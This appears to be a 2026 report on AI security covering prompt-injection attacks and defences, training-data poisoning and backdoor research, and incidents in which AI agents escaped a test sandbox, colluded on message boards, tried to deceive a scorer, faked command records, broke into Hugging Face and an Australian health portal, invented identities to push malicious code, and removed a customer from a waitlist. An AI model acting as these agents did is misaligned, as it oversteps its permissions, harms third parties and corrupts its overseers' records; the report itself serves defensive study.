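| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, using software tools | 150 | 13% |
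| Gemini 4 Argon, using software tools | 320 | 34% |
| Kimi K3, using software tools | 320 | 99% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that an attack's success depends heavily on the task and on how many times the attacker tries. If every try against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would almost always succeed. The actual figure was 63 per cent, which suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks in one narrow coding environment but did badly when it worked from a picture of a screen.

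Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's job easier by switching off the defences that Google runs outside the model and choosing harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. A model might refuse to carry out an obvious theft even after treating an email as an instruction, but an attacker can assemble a harmful act from steps that look harmless.

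Their comparison of attackers is more worrying. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but Argon broke another copy of itself in 13 per cent of the scenarios. A model that seems safe today may therefore fail against next year's stronger attackers. Defenders are improving as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection.

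A real attacker probably wouldn't get 320 tries against one manager's inbox, but anyone who can buy the same assistant can test messages on their own account and then send the manager only the one that worked.

### Filtering what the model reads

A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that looks for suspicious text before it reaches the assistant. It is easy to add, and the operator can update it without retraining anything. It will also catch the crude attacks that criminals send out in bulk.

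Malicious instructions are hard to filter out because ordinary emails are full of instructions too. "Please forward this to accounts by Friday" could come from a colleague or an attacker. A strict filter would block a lot of legitimate mail, while a lenient one lets a politely worded attack through, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. David C warns especially against blocking known phrases, since they can be reworded in endless ways.

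Monitoring also helps, because attackers seldom get everything right the first time. If the email assistant tries to use a tool it isn't allowed to use, the failed call may be the first sign that somebody is probing it.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

The most reliable defence is to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that attacks on it will sometimes succeed. Security specialists have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. David C passes on a version for AI, which is that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should fall to that party's level. A stranger can't delete the manager's emails or open her contracts, so once the assistant has read a stranger's email, it shouldn't be able to either, unless she approves.

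To summarise an inbox, the assistant needs permission to read messages and show text to the manager. It doesn't need to send, delete or mark anything, or to load a web address. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so the wording of an email can't override them. The hostile advertisement could still make the assistant leave the deadline out of its summary, but the email with the deadline would stay unread in her inbox, where she might notice it.

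Many jobs need more freedom than this. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent act while tracking where its information came from. One model writes a plan, as a short program, from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted emails and extracts the information the plan needs. Before each action, ordinary software checks where the data came from and whether the rules allow that use of it. If the manager asks the assistant to send a report to a colleague, the software can require an address from her contacts and reject one that arrived in an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with limiting an agent to approved services, where an agent that may send email can still leak secrets in a plausible message.

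Such designs are weak because people often want the agent to take orders from a document. No design can fully separate instructions from data when the user has asked the agent to treat the data as instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts users' requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves everything to whoever can edit the list. The defences worked less well on requests that left more open.

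An operator should therefore use a well-trained model and a filter to make successful attacks rare, and limit the system's permissions to reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that training the model is not enough by itself. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem anyone solves and then moves on from.

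### Poisoning the training data

A prompt injection lasts only while the hostile text is in the assistant's context or saved memory. An attacker can change the model itself by poisoning its training data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they learn from so much text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers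 that make up the weights), and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The models learned from these documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team also fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

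The experiment tested only a crude goal, making models produce gibberish, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The team also did not test whether the documents would get past a developer's data cleaning, as an attacker's would have to. But anyone can put 250 pages on the web, and checking by hand would rarely find them. If the largest model's training set were made up of documents of that length, someone who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250.

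### How clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. Their main experiment builds on an earlier discovery that a model can pass a habit on to a copy of itself through data unrelated to that habit. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 lists with no German in them.

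A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on those poisoned lists alone never replied in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture replied in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or any trace of German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German, and the model learns a precise backdoor.

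The same thing happened with a more harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests under a special instruction, the trigger. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers under that instruction 6.7 per cent of the time, about as often as before the training. When the poisoned examples made up only a fifth of the training set, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. The model's behaviour under an ordinary instruction did not change, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

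The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor. Even so, the finding means that a developer who buys data from several suppliers can't rely on testing a trial model trained on each batch separately. A poisoned batch could pass that test and still plant a backdoor once the developer combined it with the others. Testing a model trained on the whole mixture is better, but the testers would still find the backdoor only if they happened to use the trigger.

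The best defence at present is to control where data comes from. A developer can't vet the whole web, but it can be strict about the much smaller sets of examples it uses for fine-tuning. It should also record which data went into each version of a model, so that it can trace the poisoned data if something goes wrong.

### Fake models and stolen keys

Some attackers target the people who install a model rather than the model's behaviour. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a project on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the project imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a small program after downloading the project.

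On a Windows computer, that program faked loading a model while it downloaded software that steals passwords. The thieves collected saved logins, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, access keys for other computers and screenshots. They kept the download address for the data-stealing software on a separate public website, so they could change the attack without editing the project on Hugging Face.

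The project reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked the project had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. The number of victims is unknown and can't be inferred from the download count. The fake popularity was part of the attack, since people tend to trust what many others seem to have used. HiddenLayer found six more projects with nearly identical code, all uploaded two weeks earlier under another account. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI project after HiddenLayer reported it.

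People who build AI systems are valuable targets because a thief with a cloud key from their computer could change an assistant's instructions, read its conversations or replace its model with a doctored one. HiddenLayer therefore advises anyone who ran the program on Windows to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it, and to use another machine to change every password and key that was on it. Victims also need to end their open sessions, because stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login factor.

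To avoid these attacks, a company can have its staff download models only from the publisher's verified account and open anything unfamiliar on an isolated computer that holds no keys. Least privilege also helps, because a key that expires within an hour and opens only one database is much less useful to a thief. Checking a file's digital signature proves that it came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

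### Cleaning a manipulated model

A backdoor planted through poisoned training data is harder to remove than ordinary malware or a prompt injection. Responders can wipe an infected computer and reinstall its software. After a prompt injection, they can delete the hostile email and anything the assistant saved from it, and the model will work as it did before. But training stores a backdoor in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model has learned, and responders have no dependable way to remove it without affecting the rest.

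Responders could try to train the backdoor away. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German when triggered, then continued training the model on clean text alone. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. It is also hard to know whether any backdoors remain. Responders can check that the model no longer reacts to the trigger they discovered, but it may have others. Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five backdoors at once, each with its own name and language.

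Going back to a version from before the poisoning is usually safer. Developers save copies of a model during training, so this can be quick if they know when the bad data went in. A company that has only fine-tuned someone else's model can return to the original and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples. If the poison was in the web data that the developer used from the start, every saved copy may contain it. The developer then has to find and remove the poisoned documents and pay to train the model again from scratch. Until the replacement is ready, operators who can't do without the model can at least take away its tools and passwords.

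## What happened when AI agents themselves became the intruders?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped a sandbox where OpenAI was testing them. Both companies have published their findings, and outside researchers have read what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other during the break-in. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before Hugging Face was involved.

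### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service.

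In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the damage to a research prototype that it never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the prototype accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The researchers come from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

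Many of the tasks probably have no solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them remain unsolved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. Agents with an impossible task and days to work on it tended to look for another way to get a passing score.

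### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and replied, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

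On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages and using the service to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the package service late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that intruders had administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. But the incident response leaders did not grasp how much the agents were communicating, although the responders on 27 June had already seen the message board.

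OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the replacement service came online.

The repair had worked. Agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new service on 6 July, and it rejected every attempt. They got out two days later by finding a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had responded to the June break-in in the usual way, by fixing the flaw and restarting, but the break-in was caused by models that would look for another flaw. Replaying the old attack before restarting, as US federal guidance has recommended since October, would probably not have revealed the problem.

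### The break-in at Hugging Face

A new message board appeared on 8 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents eventually used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

Agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They therefore spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer instead of simply submitting these flags. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents would have received full marks if they had submitted them. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

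To learn more about the scorer, agents began looking for records of similar tests, many of which are on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the public internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent made a Hugging Face server return internal files. Once another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds stopped their other work to join in. By that afternoon, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part.

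According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system. They gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for databases and internal messaging. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents had also taken over a server rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base for the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

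When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had verified that its own published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion using a language model that sorts through security alerts and picks out related ones. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish victims from hackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. This let the company reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords to an outside company. It advises other organisations to have such a model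 ready before they need one.

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the agents out and got Modal to remove them from the rented server. Some agents noticed that their keys no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

Hugging Face's defences were only partly responsible for ending the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it.

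### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own tests were still running then, four days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

OpenAI's monitoring finally produced an alert that led to a shutdown on Sunday 19 July. The alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own internal systems. Some of these agents ran on a different research model and had found keys that the earlier agents left behind.

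| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a server outside their sandbox |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a task that the test had actually set them |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

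The agents did most of this after the alarm had gone off. The response took five and a half hours, which would be respectable against human intruders on a Sunday but was far too slow against these agents.

At this point OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in the story.

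The two companies could be confident that they were investigating one incident because Hugging Face had found three matching details: the credentials, the network name of OpenAI's package service, and the outside storage account. The credentials alone were not enough, since they had been exposed on the public internet and two separate thieves could have found them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI.

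### What it took to stop the agents

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had been using and shut down six programs they had started. Later that day, the company stopped ExploitGym from running and initially blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It removed the package service from that environment and started rebuilding the affected servers from scratch.

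By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down every job involving the prototype's model family, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July somebody found another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) still running with little traffic, and OpenAI shut that down too.

Ten days passed between the alert and the last known shutdown, even though the company owned the models and wanted them off. A large developer keeps many versions of a model for many teams, and it can switch off only the copies it knows about. OpenAI is now building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once.

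OpenAI could do all this because it controlled the computers running the models. The agents had used a rented server and other companies' accounts, but each command came from a model on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face, which did not control those computers, could cancel keys and repair its own servers, but the agents could still try again or go elsewhere until OpenAI acted.

### What the investigators disagree about

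For the first month, Hugging Face, the victim, told the public far more than OpenAI, the company responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with what OpenAI had released by late July. OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page report three weeks later, on the same day as the METR and Redwood assessment.

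Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and draws on logs from a server the agents had used. OpenAI likewise describes agents that went looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, since they could already produce the flags.

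The third explanation seems the most likely because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning, which Hugging Face never had. It is also the least reassuring for other companies. A mistaken belief about a check that nobody was running led the agents to attack a business that had little they needed, so a company can't judge whether it is a likely target by whether it has anything an agent would have reason to want.

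The outside assessment has its own weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material. It also excluded some of the most important matters, including whether the safeguards were adequate and how well the company had responded. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they say they can't rule out deliberate deception.

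The investigators also admit that they didn't want to scare companies away from inviting investigations, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for the terms, and wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

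The investigators found that at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had faked the recorded results of commands. The fakes they found were small and obvious experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, but anyone investigating such an incident relies on the same records.

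### Misaligned models or poor security

OpenAI partly accepts both explanations. It calls the agents' conduct misaligned, meaning they pursued something their developer did not intend, and says some of its security controls "needed to be strengthened". It also describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their work.

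The conduct looks less exceptional given what OpenAI found when it reviewed the prototype's training. The model had received rewards for this sort of behaviour and had learned to look for a way round when a task seemed blocked. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. Another could not set the time on a social media post as instructed, so it gave itself complete control of the machine and changed the time that way. Such probing became more common as one of the training runs went on.

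The case for blaming poor security is just as strong. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate, because it learned of the attack a week late. OpenAI had better safeguards that it was not using. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software it supplies with its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent. The company also calculates that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI and have the benefit of hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

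Many headlines called the agents "rogue". One can object that the word makes the software sound like the only party that decided anything, when OpenAI was responsible for containing it. People at OpenAI turned off the filters, gave the agents days to work on tasks that might be impossible, let the run continue after an alarm, and resumed testing two days after discovering a serious break-in. Hugging Face pointed out that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers had nothing to do with it.

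The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the models behaved well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent in the same situation called the activity malicious and refused to take part, so working conditions alone can't explain what the others did.

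Better security would probably have prevented this incident, and it is the easier of the two to fix, but it is less likely to be enough next time. The agents got out by discovering flaws that the software's makers had missed, and more capable models will find more of them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with stronger controls.

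### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, soon had an incident of its own. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

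In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One of them was suspicious and opened the file on an isolated system.

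AISI found no real-world harm and credits human caution for narrowly avoiding it. Its security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour of the alert. This response was much faster than OpenAI's, but the activity had gone unnoticed for three days.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told them what they were forbidden to do with that access. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, which counts against OpenAI's view that such conduct requires a rare combination of circumstances. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

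Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspect the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because the victim found the intruder on its own and reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew who was behind it.

### The Australian health portal and other cases

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody noticed. During an internal test on 18 June, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

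The documented harm is modest. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, OpenAI said that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. Investigators were still checking whether the agent had also entered the systems of a national health statistics agency and two state bodies. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

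The delay angered the government more than the damage did. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It told the agency that runs the portal 30 days later, by emailing a public address meant for reports of software flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles the country's cyber defence, learned of the breach on 15 September. On 24 July, ASD (2026) had published advice about the Hugging Face incident without knowing that another of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier. The government's own monitoring had also missed the intrusion, and officials are investigating why.

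This case also weakens the idea that hacking tests are the source of the problem. The agent was doing ordinary research when it met a routine refusal, and it looked for a way around it, as the spreadsheet agent had in May.

Outlook India also reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their own agents got into outside systems, though it describes no damage from them. It adds that OpenAI at first chose not to disclose some of its incidents. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had complained after the Hugging Face attack that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*. The known cases are therefore probably an undercount, and most come from organisations that checked their past records.

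Similar behaviour has occurred on a small scale outside testing. In August, ASD (2026) highlighted a case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. The customer lost only a place in a queue, but the user had not approved the removal and the customer had never dealt with the assistant.

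In its August statement on these incidents, Britain's NCSC also warned that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". The Australian and British cases support this, since in both the agents had finished or nearly finished before anyone looked. At OpenAI, the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, early enough to prevent it, but the person on call had no clear rule requiring that agents be stopped if they scan the company's network and pass messages to each other.

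## What do national cyber agencies do before an incident?

National cyber agencies do most of their work before anything goes wrong. They warn organisations about flaws and break-ins, strengthen the government's own systems, test new models for hacking ability, and advise developers on how to protect themselves. Despite this work, attackers using AI got into government systems in several countries in the second half of 2026. The agencies don't normally watch developers' test runs, so they couldn't stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

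### The attacks on Taiwan and Canada

In August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that the island had suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack in July. It did not say who was responsible, though many people suspected China. Dream, an Israeli security company, reported that in about four days the attacker mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media.

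Kevin Surace, the head of another security company, described how the attacker reportedly got in. A web interface that required no login exposed employees' names, usernames and identifiers. The AI system guessed passwords from those identifiers and used image recognition to solve the puzzles meant to block automated programs. Surace calls the attack near-autonomous rather than fully autonomous because people chose the targets, set the goals and reportedly persuaded the model that it was carrying out an authorised security test.

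On 30 November, Canada also disclosed an attack on its government networks. Over several weeks, officials had detected unauthorised activity that appeared to involve AI tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). On 25 November, the foreign ministry discovered a breach in its export permit system and took the system offline for a few days. AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Anita Anand, later said the breach had compromised about 125,000 documents and affected about 4,600 people and organisations. The attackers also hit the defence department, which had to take down a recruitment website, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026).

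The Canadian figures come from the government itself, so they are more reliable than Dream's. But the government did not name the attackers or say why it suspected AI. An outside technology analyst guessed that the speed of the activity was the reason.

Cyberattacks also disrupted the European Commission and the British government that autumn. The Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and was still restoring the last few applications four weeks later. In late November, an attack forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. The prime minister said AI tools had enabled it.

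### Executive Order 14409

Much of the current American preparation follows from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies tasks to finish within 30 or 60 days. The first deadline is 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

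| Task | Deadline | Publicly known progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directives to civilian agencies on defending their systems | 2 July | CISA's acting head promised them in June |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | Launched on 14 July; a tool for handling reports followed in August |
| Classified testing of models' hacking ability | 1 August | Results are secret |
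| A voluntary scheme for early access to new models | 1 August | Final in August, but still unpublished in mid-October |

The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### Warning people about flaws and break-ins

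The clearinghouse, which the White House named Gold Eagle, deals with duplicate and false reports of software flaws, a problem that AI has made worse. When many people can scan the same popular program with AI, its maintainers may receive dozens of reports of the same flaw, mixed with reports of flaws that don't exist. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers with little time to sort through them.

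CISA's new Gold Eagle tool takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that meet CISA's standards then go into the agency's existing system for coordinating a fix. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said that engineers from government and industry would decide which flaws to fix first and work on them together.

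Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, and evidence of results is still lacking. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Data protection matters because a list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure would be valuable to spies. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to fix first.

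Britain's NCSC runs an Early Warning service that checks the internet addresses an organisation registers against reports of suspicious activity, and alerts the organisation when it finds a match. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the agency's report for 2026, says that the service sent more than 50 million such matches in a year and that enrolment rose by 52 per cent. Many of these matches will have been minor, but ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the service told 8,500 organisations that an attacker might already be inside their systems.

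The Annual Review also counts attacks, and its most prominent number is hard to interpret.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Needed the NCSC's help | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The fall in serious attacks in the last column, from the 204 incidents in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) to 80, is poor evidence that Britain has become safer. In April 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Britain was still dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate there would have been about 130 between September and April alone. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or four a week may have been a loose description. These counts also don't measure how many attacks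 the warnings prevented.

### Hardening the government's own systems

A government can do more for its own computers, because it can order its departments to fix them. In the United States, CISA does this through the binding directives in the table. In June, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the directives would cover how agencies manage software flaws and that agencies would get access to AI platforms within days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

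Earlier this year, teams from nine British government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search for flaws in code the government had already published. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how they worked. One team passed each project through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the conclusions of the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded an apparent flaw after finding a backup mechanism. A person then checked every finding before reporting it. Another team ran traditional scanning programs, then had a model look for ways to combine the results into an attack.

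The teams reported 407 findings. In one of the most serious, a stranger could comment on a proposed code change to an important digital service, and the automated system processing the change would run commands hidden in the comment. An attacker could have used this to steal the system's keys and perhaps take over the whole project. The government says it fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

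The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the cost of staff, who were the scarcer resource because the agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. The departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place.

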